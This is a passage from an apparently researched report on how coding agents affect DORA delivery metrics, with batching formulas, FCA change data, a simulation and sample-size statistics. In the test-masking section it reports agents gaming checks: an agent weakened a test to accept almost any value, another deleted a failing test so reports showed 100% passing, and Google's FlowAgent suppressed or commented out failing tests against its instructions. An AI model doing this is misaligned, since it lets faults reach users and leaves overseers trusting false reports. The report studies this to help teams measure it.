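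Agents can also affect the change failure rate through the tests they write. If an agent weakens a test that runs before release, more faults reach production, and the rate will probably rise as people notice them. If it weakens a check that triggers rollbacks after release, the rate will probably fall because the team detects fewer failures. An agent can also write a faulty test by mistake. For example, when testing its own code for the shop's delivery charge, it might wrongly assume that a blank postcode means free delivery and write a test that passes when the charge is zero.

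A team can reduce the risk by not letting the people or agents judged by the failure count do the counting. For example, someone outside the team could check a sample of the agent's classifications against the incident records. The team can also use permissions to prevent a coding agent from editing the checks that determine whether its own release has failed.

### Do speed and stability go together?

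DORA is best known for finding that teams don't have to choose between speed and stability. According to Harvey, the metrics are correlated for most teams, and the best performers do well on all five. This correlation doesn't show that a team can speed up without more failures, so faster releases from agents may still be a concern.

Forsgren, Humble and Kim report that throughput and stability already moved together in 2014, but the change failure rate did not correlate significantly with the other metrics that year. The link with stability must therefore have come from recovery time rather than from failed changes. From 2015 onwards, DORA found that high performers were better on both speed and change failure rate, apart from the anomalies in its tiers.

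Automation is a plausible reason for the pattern. According to the CD Foundation (2025), an industry body that promotes continuous delivery, teams automate their deployments to make them faster and find that the deployments also become more reliable. Automation would then be a common cause of speed and stability. This does not imply that speed itself makes releases safer.

Three invented teams show the difference. Each doubles its deployments without improving its tests or its tools.

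| Team | Deployments per week | Change failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, then 4 | 20%, then 24% |
| B | 10, then 20 | 12%, then 16% |
| C | 50, then 100 | 5%, then 8% |

All three teams became less stable when they sped up, even though the fastest team had the lowest failure rate both before and after the change. A survey at either time would find that faster teams are more stable, but this correlation exists because Team C has better automation than Team A.

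A coding agent can have this effect because it speeds up the writing of code, while the tests, the release process and the number of reviewers may stay the same. Pratik Mistry, who runs technology consulting at the software company Radixweb, told the publication LeadDev of cases where a faster cycle meant that AI-written code got little or no manual review and more defects escaped. RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025) reports that DORA's 2025 survey also associated AI adoption with both higher throughput and higher instability.

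DORA's researchers illustrate how correlations can mislead in their 2023 report, using the example of American mozzarella consumption and doctorates in civil engineering, which had a correlation of 0.96 over ten years because both grew. The researchers draw diagrams of possible causes to decide what to adjust for, and acknowledge that they can't capture everything. To find out what happens when a team speeds up, researchers have to follow that team over time, and preferably compare it with similar teams that didn't speed up.

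### A million changes at British financial firms

The best independent evidence on release frequency comes from *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom. The FCA examined how firms manage technology changes and what happens when those changes fail. According to Morgan Lewis' *FCA Publishes Report on Implementing Technology Change* (2021), such failures were consistently among the top causes of disruption and accounted for 17% of "material" incidents.

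*What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes* (Johnston, 2021) reports that the FCA analysed more than a million production changes. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that the changes dated from 2019, that the FCA also used questionnaires and workshops, and that 1.6% of changes caused an incident. There were 13,767 incidents, and 14% of them affected customers. That is around 80 customer-affecting incidents per firm, which implies a sample of about 24 firms.

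The firms' records avoid some of the problems of a survey, and the review gives a reason to prefer them. According to Johnston, most firms rated their own change management as mature, although failed changes were a leading cause of incidents. The boards that approved major changes did little to identify the bad ones. They approved more than 90% of the changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. Johnston writes for Kosli, which sells software that automates such controls, but the approval figures come from the FCA.

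The change failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. It falls from 1.6% to about 0.2% if only incidents that affected customers count. It also depends on the kind of change. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, while emergency changes did so 1.5% of the time, slightly less than average. The FCA thought firms might take more care with emergency changes. A bank could therefore lower its overall rate by making more small changes, without making its major ones safer.

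Like DORA, the FCA found that firms with smaller and more frequent releases had higher success rates than firms with longer release cycles. It also found that firms that used agile methods (working in short cycles) effectively were less likely to have an incident. But Fintech and Digital Assets' *Implementing Technology Change Successes and Pitfalls in Financial Services* (2021) points out that the firms with more frequent releases also used the public cloud more and relied less on old technology. Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms with less old technology also had higher success rates. Firms that spent a larger share of their technology budget on change had fewer incidents.

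The FCA's data is therefore evidence, independent of DORA, that firms that release more often tend to have fewer failures. It doesn't show whether a bank with old systems would have fewer failures if it released more often. The data also comes from 2019, years before coding agents were in everyday use. Firms that released quickly then had usually built the systems to support it, but a firm can now buy much of the speed without those systems.

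### Bugs that never count as failures

Sallin and colleagues asked the Swiss Post team whether the stability metrics would reveal a team trading quality for speed. They describe the answers as sceptical, but only six people took part in the survey and just one clearly disagreed. Their example is more persuasive. Suppose a team gets faster by no longer running regression tests on the less critical parts of a system, and users run into more bugs as a result. If none of the bugs is serious enough to count as a failure, the stability metrics stay the same.

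LeadDev's *DORA metrics are lying to you and AI is making it worse* (2026) goes further and argues that the metrics can improve while engineers understand their systems less and less. It describes an outage that a rollback ended within minutes, though nobody on the call could explain why it worked. The cause was a "dark" deployment (a release that is running but not yet visible to users) by a team that insisted it could not be responsible. The short recovery time made the incident look like a success. The article draws on personal experience and has no data on how common such cases are.

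Despite its title, the article calls the metrics "not useless" and recommends keeping them. It suggests that teams attach a note to each critical system's figures, listing the definitions, the systems it depends on and the known limits. It also recommends discussing at least one recent incident in detail at every review. Teams could then see whether a low change failure rate reflects sound changes or merely quick rollbacks.

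Thoughtworks' *DORA metrics* (2026) calls the metrics "more important than ever" in AI-assisted development and contrasts them with counting lines of generated code. This defence is fair, because an agent can produce any number of lines that nobody needs, whereas someone has to deal with a failed deployment in production. If a single service keeps the same definition of failure and its failures are counted independently, a rise in the change failure rate is good evidence that a larger share of releases is visibly failing. A low rate is much weaker evidence that the changes are good, because a team can also get a low rate by missing failures.

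## How volume and batch size move the change failure rate

Despite its name, the change failure rate is a share of deployments, not changes, and one deployment may contain a single change or fifty. A team can therefore double or halve its rate by grouping its changes into larger or smaller releases, even if the quality of its code stays the same. Agents make such shifts likely because they can increase both the number of changes and the number of releases.

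### The chance that a batch fails

Suppose every change has the same probability p of carrying a fault that forces someone to step in after release, and that faults in different changes are independent. A single change is sound with probability 1 − p. A deployment of n changes succeeds only if all n are sound, and the probability of that is (1 − p)^n. The deployment fails in all other cases:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

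If a team makes 100 changes a week and each has a 2% chance of being faulty (p = 2%), on average two changes a week will be faulty, however the team groups them.

| Changes per deployment | Deployments per week | Change failure rate | Failed deployments per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 9.6% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 18.3% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2 | 63.6% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 86.7% | 0.9 |

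With ten changes per deployment, the change failure rate is nine times as high as with one. The number of failed deployments is slightly lower, because two faulty changes sometimes go out together and count as one failure.

Small batches still make failures easier to reverse and diagnose. Rolling back a deployment of ten changes usually removes nine sound ones, and the engineer on call has ten possible causes to examine. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) reports that OANDA, a currency-trading company, released its own software continuously but also supplied it to banks that did not allow continuous releases. Each release to a bank contained thousands of changes, and the causes of failures were much harder to find.

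DORA's *Working in small batches* recommends small batches to counter the instability that often follows AI adoption, but warns against splitting work up and then regrouping it before release. The formula shows why splitting and regrouping achieves so little. If the team splits each change into two halves, each with a 1% chance of failure, but still releases everything in the same ten deployments, each deployment has 20 changes and an 18.2% chance of failing. To lower the rate, the team has to release more often, which leaves fewer changes in each release, as Google's *Canarying Releases* notes.

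Regulation Tomorrow reports that the FCA found higher success rates at firms with smaller, more frequent releases. Arithmetic may also partly explain this finding. If those firms logged each release as one change, their success rates would have been higher even if their code was no better than anyone else's.

Real changes don't all have the same p. *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection* (2026) criticises test systems that group commits by time or number without considering how risky each one is. Grouping changes into releases this way has the same problem. Suppose ten of the 100 changes each have an 11% chance of failing and the other 90 each have a 1% chance, so the average is still 2%. If each of the ten deployments has one risky change, the change failure rate is 18.7%. If all the risky changes are in one deployment, it is 15.5%.

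Changes can also conflict with each other. Savor and colleagues give the example of two releases that would each work alone but need opposite values for the same setting. Such conflicts make large batches fail more often than the formula predicts.

With these reservations, a team can use the formula in reverse to estimate p from its change failure rate and its usual batch size:

p = 1 − (1 − change failure rate)^(1/n)

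A change failure rate of 18.3% with ten changes per deployment and a rate of 2% with one change per deployment both give a per-change failure probability of p = 2%. When a team changes how often it releases, p is a fairer basis than the change failure rate for comparing the months before and after.

### A lower rate with more failures

The change failure rate can also improve while users experience more failures. Suppose a team makes 100 deployments a month and five fail. After adopting agents, it makes 300 a month and 12 fail. The rate has fallen from 5% to 4%, but failures have more than doubled. At 300 deployments, the rate would have to fall below about 1.7% for the team to have fewer failures than before.

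These figures don't show whether the code improved. If every deployment carried one change in both months, the chance that a change fails fell from 5% to 4%. But if the team made 300 changes in each month, releasing them three at a time in the first and one at a time in the second, that chance rose from 1.7% to 4%, and the change failure rate fell only because the batches were smaller.

Something similar may have happened in a real team. Alenezi cites a 2026 study by Gunawan and colleagues of one team that added AI to its delivery pipeline. Deployments rose from 2.1 to 3.4 a week, and the change failure rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7%. Multiplying the two gives about 0.30 failed deployments a week both before and after, but a reader who saw only the rate would think failures had become much rarer. The study covered only 42 changes over two sprints (short, fixed periods of work), so the rate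 is based on a handful of failures.

Hotfixes can also make the rate look better, and the effect grows with the number of hotfixes. Swarmia, which sells engineering metrics software, recommends excluding deployments that only fix an earlier failure from the denominator, because otherwise they count as successful improvements. Without its two hotfixes, the online shop from the first section has a rate of 3/10, or 30%, instead of 25%.

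Some rules for identifying failures depend on volume too. OANDA had no database of failures, so Savor and colleagues assumed that a second deployment of the same software within 48 hours repaired a critical error in the first. If a team using this rule went from weekly to daily releases, the rule would count nearly every deployment as a failure.

### A simulated team with and without AI

Alenezi's simulation combines these effects with assumptions about how AI changes the work. It models eight developers for 52 weeks, after a four-week warm-up. A human-written change takes 12 hours on average and contains about 0.3 defects per 100 lines. Developers never run out of work, so anyone who finishes a change early starts another.

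Finished changes wait in a queue for review. Reviewers find at most 35% of the defects, and fewer in large changes. Automated tests then catch a fixed share of those that remain, and a developer or an agent repairs them. Releases go out on a schedule and include every change waiting for release, so batch size depends on how quickly changes arrive. Of the defects that reach production, 30% cause an immediate failure. A quarter of the others surface after 80 working hours on average and lead to a hotfix.

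Alenezi runs the simulation for two teams. The low-capability (weak) team has two reviewers, tests that catch 55% of the remaining defects, and a release every 16 working hours. The high-capability (strong) team has four reviewers, tests that catch 85%, and a release every two working hours. It also writes smaller changes and can roll back more of its failures. Alenezi chose the settings to be plausible, and neither team represents a real organisation.

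AI enters through the two constructs from the first section, AI-generated code and agentic action. Each has six parameters.

| Assumed effect | Value in the main runs | Range in the sensitivity runs |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-generated code** | | |
| Time saved in writing a change | 40% | −20% to 60% |
| Size of a change | 1.5 times | 1 to 2 times |
| Defects per line | 1.35 times | 0.8 to 1.8 times |
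| Time to review a change of a given size | 1.3 times | 1 to 1.6 times |
| Reviewers' chance of spotting a defect | 0.8 times | 0.6 to 1 times |
| Extra time to diagnose a failure | 40% | 0% to 80% |
| **Agentic action** | | |
| Share of defects missed by existing tests that agents' tests catch | 40% | 10% to 70% |
| Share of detected defects that agents mask | 15% | 0% to 30% |
| Time saved in repairing a failed test run | 75% | 50% to 90% |
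| Reduction in the time between releases | 50% | 20% to 70% |
| Time saved in diagnosing failures | 40% | 10% to 60% |
| Share of fix-forward repairs that agents replace with rollbacks | 50% | 20% to 80% |

Nobody has measured any of the twelve values directly. Alenezi based some on related studies and assumed others, including the masking rate. The values for agentic action apply at full intensity, when agents do all the work available to them. In the results below, AI writes 75% of changes where AI-generated code is included, and agents work at 75% of full intensity where agentic action is included.

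| | Deployments per week | Planned deployments per week | Change failure rate | Failed deployments per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak team** | | | | |
| No AI | 3.6 | 2.5 | 23.5% | 0.85 |
| AI-generated code | 5.2 | 2.5 | 31.4% | 1.64 |
| Agentic action | 4.8 | 4.0 | 16.7% | 0.81 |
| Both | 6.2 | 4.0 | 28.9% | 1.78 |
| **Strong team** | | | | |
| No AI | 17.8 | 17.5 | 1.8% | 0.31 |
| AI-generated code | 19.5 | 19.0 | 3.2% | 0.63 |
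| Agentic action | 23.3 | 23.0 | 1.7% | 0.41 |
| Both | 27.4 | 26.8 | 3.1% | 0.84 |

AI-generated code raises the change failure rate of both teams. The weak team's rate goes up by a third, from 23.5% to 31.4%, but its failures almost double. The rate rises less than the number of failures because all of the team's extra deployments are hotfixes, which cannot fail in the simulation. The team still makes 2.5 planned deployments a week because its timetable hasn't changed. As a share of planned deployments alone, failures would rise from 34% to 66%.

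The strong team makes few hotfixes, so its change failure rate is a better guide. That rate rises from 1.8% to 3.2%, while failures double from 0.31 to 0.63 a week.

With agentic action, the weak team's change failure rate falls from 23.5% to 16.7%, a drop of 29%, but its failures fall by only 5%, from 0.85 to 0.81 a week. Agents shorten the time between releases, which shrinks the average deployment from 10.7 changes to 6.7. Most of the improvement in the rate therefore comes from smaller batches.

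The strong team's change failure rate stays nearly flat, at 1.8% without agents and 1.7% with them, but its failures rise from 0.31 to 0.41 a week. A team that tracked only the rate would miss this increase. With agents, the team releases more often and more of its changes are faulty, with defects that reach production rising from 0.026 to 0.036 per change.

Alenezi had expected agentic action to offset the harm from AI-generated code, but in the weak team it barely does. Adding agents when the team already uses AI-generated code lowers its change failure rate from 31.4% to 28.9%, but failures rise from 1.64 to 1.78 a week. Smaller batches reduce the chance of failure by a smaller proportion when changes are more likely to be faulty. If each change has a 2% chance of being faulty, going from ten changes per deployment to five cuts the chance of failure from 18.3% to 9.6%, or nearly half.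 If each has a 10% chance, the same reduction in batch size cuts it from 65% to 41%, or a little more than a third.

### Why masking hurts the team with better tests

The strong team's escaped defects rise because of masking. A strong test suite catches more faults, so an agent has more failing tests and more opportunities to hide one. The weak team's tests miss many of those faults.

We can use Alenezi's values to work this out for 100 defects that reach the tests. At 75% intensity, agents' own tests catch 30% of the defects that the existing tests miss. Agents also handle 75% of the test failures and mask the defect in 15% of those, so they hide about 11% of the defects that the tests catch.

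| Of 100 defects that reach the tests | Weak team | Strong team |
|---|---|---|
| Reach production without agents | 45 | 15 |
| With agents, no test catches them | 31.5 | 10.5 |
| With agents, a test catches them but the agent masks them | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| Reach production with agents | 39.2 | 20.6 |

The weak team gains more from the extra tests than it loses to masking. The strong team has little to gain from extra tests, and 37% more defects reach its users. If the other values stay the same, the strong team is worse off once agents mask about 7% of the defects they handle, and the weak team is worse off once they mask about 26%.

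The masking rate is unknown, but agents do mask faults in practice. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) examines 300 reports from a system of agents that wrote and repaired tests for a business application's user interface. One test required a value to equal 5. On its fourth repair attempt, an agent changed the test to accept almost any value except zero or nothing. In another case, an agent deleted a test it couldn't get to pass, and the system then reported that 100% of the remaining tests had passed. The paper doesn't give a rate for such cases, and the system was a prototype whose agents often failed to produce a working test.

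Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Developers in the Flow*, report larger numbers from Google. Their FlowAgent proposes repairs when a change fails its tests before it joins the main copy of the code. Three experienced developers judged its proposals for 195 failures and found 131 (67%) correct. FlowAgent checks that the tests pass before it offers a repair, so even a wrong proposal can turn a failing build into a passing one. Some proposals made the test system ignore the failing test, and others wrapped the check in code that suppressed the error. FlowAgent sometimes commented out failing tests even though its instructions clearly prohibited this.

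The 33% of proposals that were wrong or not quite right is not a masking rate, because it may include proposals that were only imprecise. Also, when a failing test is out of date, changing it is the right repair. At Google, developers decide whether to use each proposal. They previewed FlowAgent's repairs on 65,069 changes and applied them on 28,554. Alenezi's masking concerns agents whose repairs go through without such a decision.

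Agents don't seem to be removing tests on a large scale. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that pull requests with detectable agent involvement more often add tests, while those without it more often modify or delete existing ones. But people can have good reasons to delete tests, and the comparison doesn't show which deletions hid a fault.

New tests can also enforce faulty behaviour. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) put artificial faults into 145 past pull requests from three open-source projects. They kept only faults that the projects' own tests missed but that some test could detect. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, between 2.4% and 4.8% of its tests revealed the fault, while 8% to 17% checked for the faulty behaviour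 as if it were correct and would fail if a developer later repaired the fault. Common test-generation tools keep only tests that pass on the current code, so they would have discarded the tests that revealed a fault.

This makes Alenezi's assumption that agents' tests catch 40% of otherwise missed defects look optimistic. If the tests caught 4%, the strong team would let about 24 of 100 defects reach production, instead of 15 without agents, and the weak team would let through 50 instead of 45. But an agent with a good description of the intended behaviour might do better than the model in this experiment, which had to work largely from the faulty code.

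Alenezi recommends that agents not change or disable tests without human approval, and that teams track defects that escape after an agent's repair separately from those that escape after a person's. Tracking them separately would let a team estimate its own masking rate.

### Which assumptions drive the results

To find out why AI-generated code raises the change failure rate, Alenezi ran the simulation with all 64 combinations of its six effects switched on or off. Alenezi then used a Shapley decomposition, which defines an effect's contribution as the average difference it makes when added to the others in every possible order. This method fairly divides between two effects any part of the result that depends on both.

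| Effect of AI-generated code | Contribution to the weak team's rate | Contribution to the strong team's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Faster writing | +14.3% | +37.9% |
| Larger changes | +12.6% | +15.0% |
| More defects per line | +7.6% | +31.2% |
| Defects that are harder to spot in review | +1.9% | +8.1% |

The percentages are relative to each team's rate without AI. Faster writing contributes most in both teams, although it doesn't make any individual change worse. Developers who write faster produce more changes, and because the deployment timetable stays the same, each deployment carries more of them. A team could therefore see its change failure rate rise after adopting AI even if the AI's code were as good as the team's own.

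This result assumes that developers use the time they save to write more. Alenezi also ran a version with fixed demand, in which AI shortens the writing time but developers start new changes at the old pace. AI-generated code then raises the weak team's rate to 29.6% instead of 31.4%, and the strong team's to 2.5% instead of 3.2%. Failures rise by 57% for the weak team and 42% for the strong team, instead of roughly doubling. Part of the harm therefore comes from more volume, and the rest from larger, more faulty changes.

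A second decomposition measures how much each of the strong team's advantages protects it when it adopts both kinds of AI. Better deployment tools, with faster releases, detection and rollback, do most to limit the rise in the change failure rate. They reduce the rise by 4.7 percentage points but add 0.22 failures a week. Better tests prevent 0.32 of the extra failures a week, but the rate rises by 0.7 points more because the team makes fewer hotfixes, which lower the rate by adding to the number of changes. A manager who compared only the effects on the rate would choose the deployment tools, and the team would have more failures than with better tests. Writing smaller changes limits the rise in both the rate and the number of failures.

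For the sensitivity runs, Alenezi drew 600 sets of values for the twelve AI parameters from the ranges in the table above. AI-generated code raised the change failure rate in about 97% of the sets for each team, even though the ranges included AI code with fewer defects than human code. Agentic action lowered the weak team's rate in 99% of the sets but lowered the strong team's rate in only half.

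The strong team's result depended almost entirely on the masking rate. Agentic action lowered the team's change failure rate in every set with masking below 5%, in 72% of those between 10% and 15%, and in 2.5% of those at 20% or more. With masking between 10% and 15%, it reduced failures per week in only 13% of the sets.

All of these results come from a model. The 97% is a share of the settings that Alenezi tried, not the probability that AI-generated code will raise a real team's failure rate. Trying other values also can't reveal an error in the model's structure. The simulation leaves out gradual releases, services that depend on each other and hotfixes that fail. Real hotfixes sometimes fail, but in the model they always succeed, which lowers the weak team's failure rate. Alenezi therefore puts more weight on the direction of the effects than on their size, and uses a further simulation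 of thousands of teams to work out how a field study could test them.

The batching formula needs much weaker assumptions. Any team that releases the same changes in smaller groups should expect a lower change failure rate, whether or not Alenezi's values for AI are correct.

### Planned deployment frequency and failure intensity

To separate these effects, Alenezi reports failure intensity as well as planned deployment frequency. Failure intensity is the number of failed deployments per week. It equals the change failure rate multiplied by deployment frequency, so a team that already records both can calculate it.

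Planned deployment frequency shows when a rise in deployment frequency comes from repairs. With AI-generated code, the weak team's deployment frequency rises by 44%, but its planned deployments stay at 2.5 a week. Failure intensity shows when the change failure rate has fallen because batches are smaller, as in the same team's 29% drop with agents. Alenezi advises managers not to credit AI with a higher deployment frequency or a lower change failure rate unless planned deployment frequency and failure intensity also improve.

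Failure intensity is also closer to operational risk, which depends on how many losses occur in a year. If a team doubles its output to 200 changes a week and releases them singly, with p still at 2%, it has four failures a week instead of two. Its users are worse off, but the change failure rate is still 2%. Failure intensity alone would be an unfair measure of the agents' code, which is no worse than before. The team also needs the number of changes to tell whether failures rose because it released more changes or because the code got worse.

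Batching affects failure intensity too, though less than it affects the rate. The team with 100 changes a week could cut its weekly failures from 2 to 0.9 by releasing everything once a week, but it would still have as many faulty changes, and each rollback would remove a week's work. The two extra figures also do not count faults that have not yet caused a failure, including any that an agent has masked.

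Failure intensity also doesn't account for severity. Savor and colleagues compared Facebook's monthly deployments from 2008 to 2014 with more than 4,750 failures, which employees had logged at three levels of severity. Total failures grew with volume, but critical ones stayed almost constant. In the trend lines, every 10,000 additional deployments a month came with about 4 more critical failures, 13 more of medium priority and 61 more of low priority. These figures predate coding agents, and Facebook invested heavily in its release tools, so a company whose deployments multiply today can't assume the same pattern. It can, however, count failures separately at each level of severity.

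How a team releases software also affects how much harm a failure does. Brooker (2022) explains on his engineering blog that releasing to a few machines or customers first limits how far a fault spreads but doesn't make the fault less likely. A team that starts sending every release to 1% of its users first could have the same failure intensity as before, even though most of its failures now reach very few people.

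## How much data it takes to detect a deterioration

A team with a steady change failure rate of 5% and 40 deployments a quarter expects two failures a quarter. By chance alone, it will have four or more in about 14% of quarters. If failures double from two to four just after the team adopts agents, it can't tell from that quarter's figures whether its underlying failure rate has changed. It would need more data to tell, and a single service may take years to produce enough.

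### Deployments needed before and after

Suppose the team compares its change failure rate before and after adopting agents. If nothing has changed, the comparison should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time, which is its significance level. If the rate has risen by a given amount, the comparison should detect the rise 80% of the time, which is its power. For a rise from p₁ to p₂, the standard formula gives the number of deployments n that the team needs in each period:

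n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. The expression in square brackets is the chance variation in the two rates. Because the formula divides by the square of the rise, detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many deployments.

For a rise from 5% to 10%, the brackets come to 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² gives 55, and 55 × 7.85 is about 430.

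| Rise in the change failure rate | Deployments needed in each period | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 430 | About 2 years at 200 deployments a year |
| 23.5% to 31.4% (Alenezi's weak team with AI-generated code) | 500 | 2.7 years before, 1.8 years after |
| 1.8% to 3.2% (Alenezi's strong team with AI-generated code) | 1,950 | About 2 years at 18 deployments a week |
| 5% to 6% (Google's worked example) | 8,150 | 163 years before, 145 years after |

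The company in Google's example makes 50 deployments in the year before AI and 56 in the year after. If its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%, it would expect 2.5 failures in the first year and 3.4 in the second. Even so, the second year would have fewer failures than the first about 28% of the time.

Google chose these numbers to illustrate a budget, and a company with more releases would need less time. At the 5,978 deployments a year that paddo reports for Stripe's payment systems, the same comparison would need about 16 months of data on each side. But Google also recommends using the change failure rate as an early warning, and the rate could not serve that purpose in Google's own example.

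Few teams will use the same agent for even two years. Google describes leaps in AI capabilities "in a matter of months rather than years", so data from the period after adoption would mix the results of several models. If a model stays in use for six months, a team with 18 deployments a week would make about 470 deployments with it. If the team's original rate was 1.8%, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 5%, nearly three times as high.

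A team that only wants to detect a rise in the failure rate can use a one-sided test, which cuts the 430 deployments to about 340. If years of consistent records have also established that the old rate was 5%, the team needs only about 150 new deployments. But the old records are a fair baseline only if the team still counts failures the same way and hasn't changed its batch size.

A team can also detect a problem sooner with failure intensity than with the change failure rate. To detect a change from a to b failures a week, it needs about 7.85 × (a + b) / (b − a)² weeks of data in each period. In Alenezi's simulation, AI-generated code raises the weak team's failures from 0.85 to 1.64 a week. Detecting that increase takes about 31 weeks of data in each period. Detecting the problem with the change failure rate takes roughly two years or more, because the extra hotfixes hold the rate down.

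### Failures that share a cause

These calculations assume that deployments fail independently of one another. This is less likely to be true when developers use the same model. Eight developers writing code by hand tend to make different mistakes, though they may share some habits. If all eight use the same model and it mishandles time zones, several of their services could fail when the clocks change.

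Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of deployments in a group that share a possible cause, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of any two deployments in that group. Dividing the total number of deployments by the design effect gives the effective sample, which is the number of independent deployments that would be equally informative.

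| Deployments per group (m) | Correlation (r) | Design effect | Deployments needed to detect a rise from 5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 430 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 1.38 | 600 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 840 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 2,570 |

The correlations in the table are invented, so a team would have to estimate its own. Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. Ignoring it also causes extra false alarms, because the team treats a burst of failures with one cause as several separate pieces of evidence. With a design effect of 1.95, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 16% of the time.

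If one model writes every change, all the deployments belong to a single group, and the effective sample cannot exceed 1/r. With a correlation r of 0.01, the limit is 100 deployments, whether the model has made 1,000 or 10,000. Pooling many teams doesn't remove this limit if they all use the same model.

The limit matters to a team that wants to draw conclusions about agents in general or about the next model. If a team only wants to know whether its current model is failing more often, the model's habits are part of what it is measuring. It then only has to allow for smaller groups of related failures, such as several releases that fail because of one mistaken instruction.

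### Why average recovery times are unreliable

Failed deployment recovery time is even harder to compare, because only failed deployments have one. At a failure rate of 5%, 430 deployments yield about 22 recovery times. These also vary widely, since most failures end quickly but a few last hours or days.

Brooker (2026), in *What do you mean?*, gives an example in which the median recovery takes 30 minutes but one in 100 takes at least 10 hours. He assumes a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, so the mean is just over an hour. He warns that he chose this distribution for convenience.

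Customers have a worse experience than the mean outage length suggests, because they are more likely to run into a long outage than a short one. According to Brooker, the outage a customer runs into lasts around six hours on average. Under his formula, the customer waits half that time on average, about three hours, for the outage to end.

In Brooker's example, the standard deviation of recovery times is about 142 minutes, twice the mean. For a team with 20 failures a year, the yearly mean would vary by about 32 minutes in either direction by chance. If every recovery then began to take twice as long, the team would need about 170 failures before the change and 170 after to detect it reliably by comparing means. Comparing the logarithms of the times, which here amounts to comparing medians, would reduce this to about 54 in each period. Alenezi's strong team has about 16 failures a year, so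 it would need more than three years of data from each period, even using logarithms.

In 2021, Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, tested the problem on real incidents in *Incident Metrics in SRE*. He used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random draws. The slides for *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) give the sizes of Davidovič's datasets. Company A had 798 incidents (173 in 2019), Company B had 350 (103 in 2019) and Company C had 2,186 (609 in 2019).

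Nash (2022) explains the design in her talk *Rethinking Reliability*. Davidovič split a company's incidents into two halves at random and shortened those in one half, as if the company had bought a tool that always worked. He then compared the mean durations of the two halves and repeated the procedure many times.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the mean looked worse, although the tool worked | 38% | 40% | 20% |
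| Runs in which the mean improved by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

Arnott's *What are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes these results from the study. They cover incidents of all kinds, and a team that counts only failed deployments would usually have far fewer incidents. Davidovič tested improvements, but the same noise would hide a deterioration. He concludes that such averages are "poorly suited for decision making or trend analysis" about production incidents.

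Nash and her colleagues at the software company Verica repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, shortening incidents by 10%. The mean still rose in about a third of the runs. Brooker's example helps explain why. With 85 recoveries in each half, chance alone moves the difference between the means by about 22 minutes in a typical run, while shortening every recovery by 10% lowers the mean by only 7 minutes.

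A team can't reliably see a modest change in its averages, but a fall in the typical recovery time from 40 minutes to 2 would be obvious after a handful of failures. Verica wants companies to stop using mean time to resolve altogether, which goes too far when the change is large.

### Long incidents and severe incidents

Verica's other finding undermines recovery time as a measure of harm. The company runs the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public incident reports. In 2021 it held 1,803 reports from 598 organisations, according to ITOps Times. By 2022 it held nearly 10,000 and also recorded severity, according to Cyentia Institute's *The 2022 VOID Report* (2022). Among about 7,000 incidents with both a duration and a severity, Nash reports no correlation between the two, apart from a tiny effect at two companies.

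Two opposite effects could explain this. In a statement that Silicon UK published, Nash recalls some people had expected long incidents to be worse, while others thought companies would put everyone to work on a severe incident and end it sooner. Minor incidents can also stay open because nobody is in a hurry. At the video company Wistia, a minor incident about updating some logs lasted 116 hours.

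The severity ratings mostly come from the companies' own status pages, and companies may rate incidents differently or leave out embarrassing ones. But if the finding holds for failed deployments, a shorter recovery time is weak evidence that failures are doing less harm. Google's cost formula, which multiplies the hours of failure by a fixed hourly cost, would then be wrong for individual failures as well as for rare catastrophes.

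### Faster recovery with more failures

Agents can considerably speed up recovery from simple faults. An agent can compare an alert with the latest deployment and roll that deployment back before a person starts to investigate. PagerDuty, which sells incident management software, reports that its customer ResultsCX used automated diagnostics to cut its resolution time from 40 minutes to 2. Google's *AI in SRE* describes the development of agents for "complex on-call responsibilities".

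The effect may be the opposite for hard incidents. InfoQ (2026) discusses the "Leftover Principle", the idea that automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the unusual and ambiguous cases. People also get less practice, and Great Circle (2026) argues that engineers who rarely troubleshoot by hand get worse at it and know less about their systems when an incident starts. Reed, in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, describes incidents involving AI and warns that relying on it too much can double recovery times.

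In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache, who works for the incident-software company Rootly, points to another cause of delay. When a service breaks, engineers have long looked up who wrote the faulty code and asked that person for help. They can still find a name in version control, but that person may have prompted an assistant and never learned how the code works. An agent may partly make up for this by explaining the code, but it may not be able to explain why the team wanted it.

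The debate about putting agents first on call is mainly about what happens when an incident is too hard for the agent. Tane expects an agent to recognise a new kind of problem and page a person with the evidence it has gathered. He has founded a company on this idea, though he thinks most teams won't adopt it. Hochstein doubts that the handover will go so smoothly. He compares agents to automatic control systems, which need to be complex to handle many situations but become hard for people to understand when they fail. He can imagine engineers fighting agents that keep trying to repair the system. He also expects better models to behave in more complex ways, which would not make them easier to predict.

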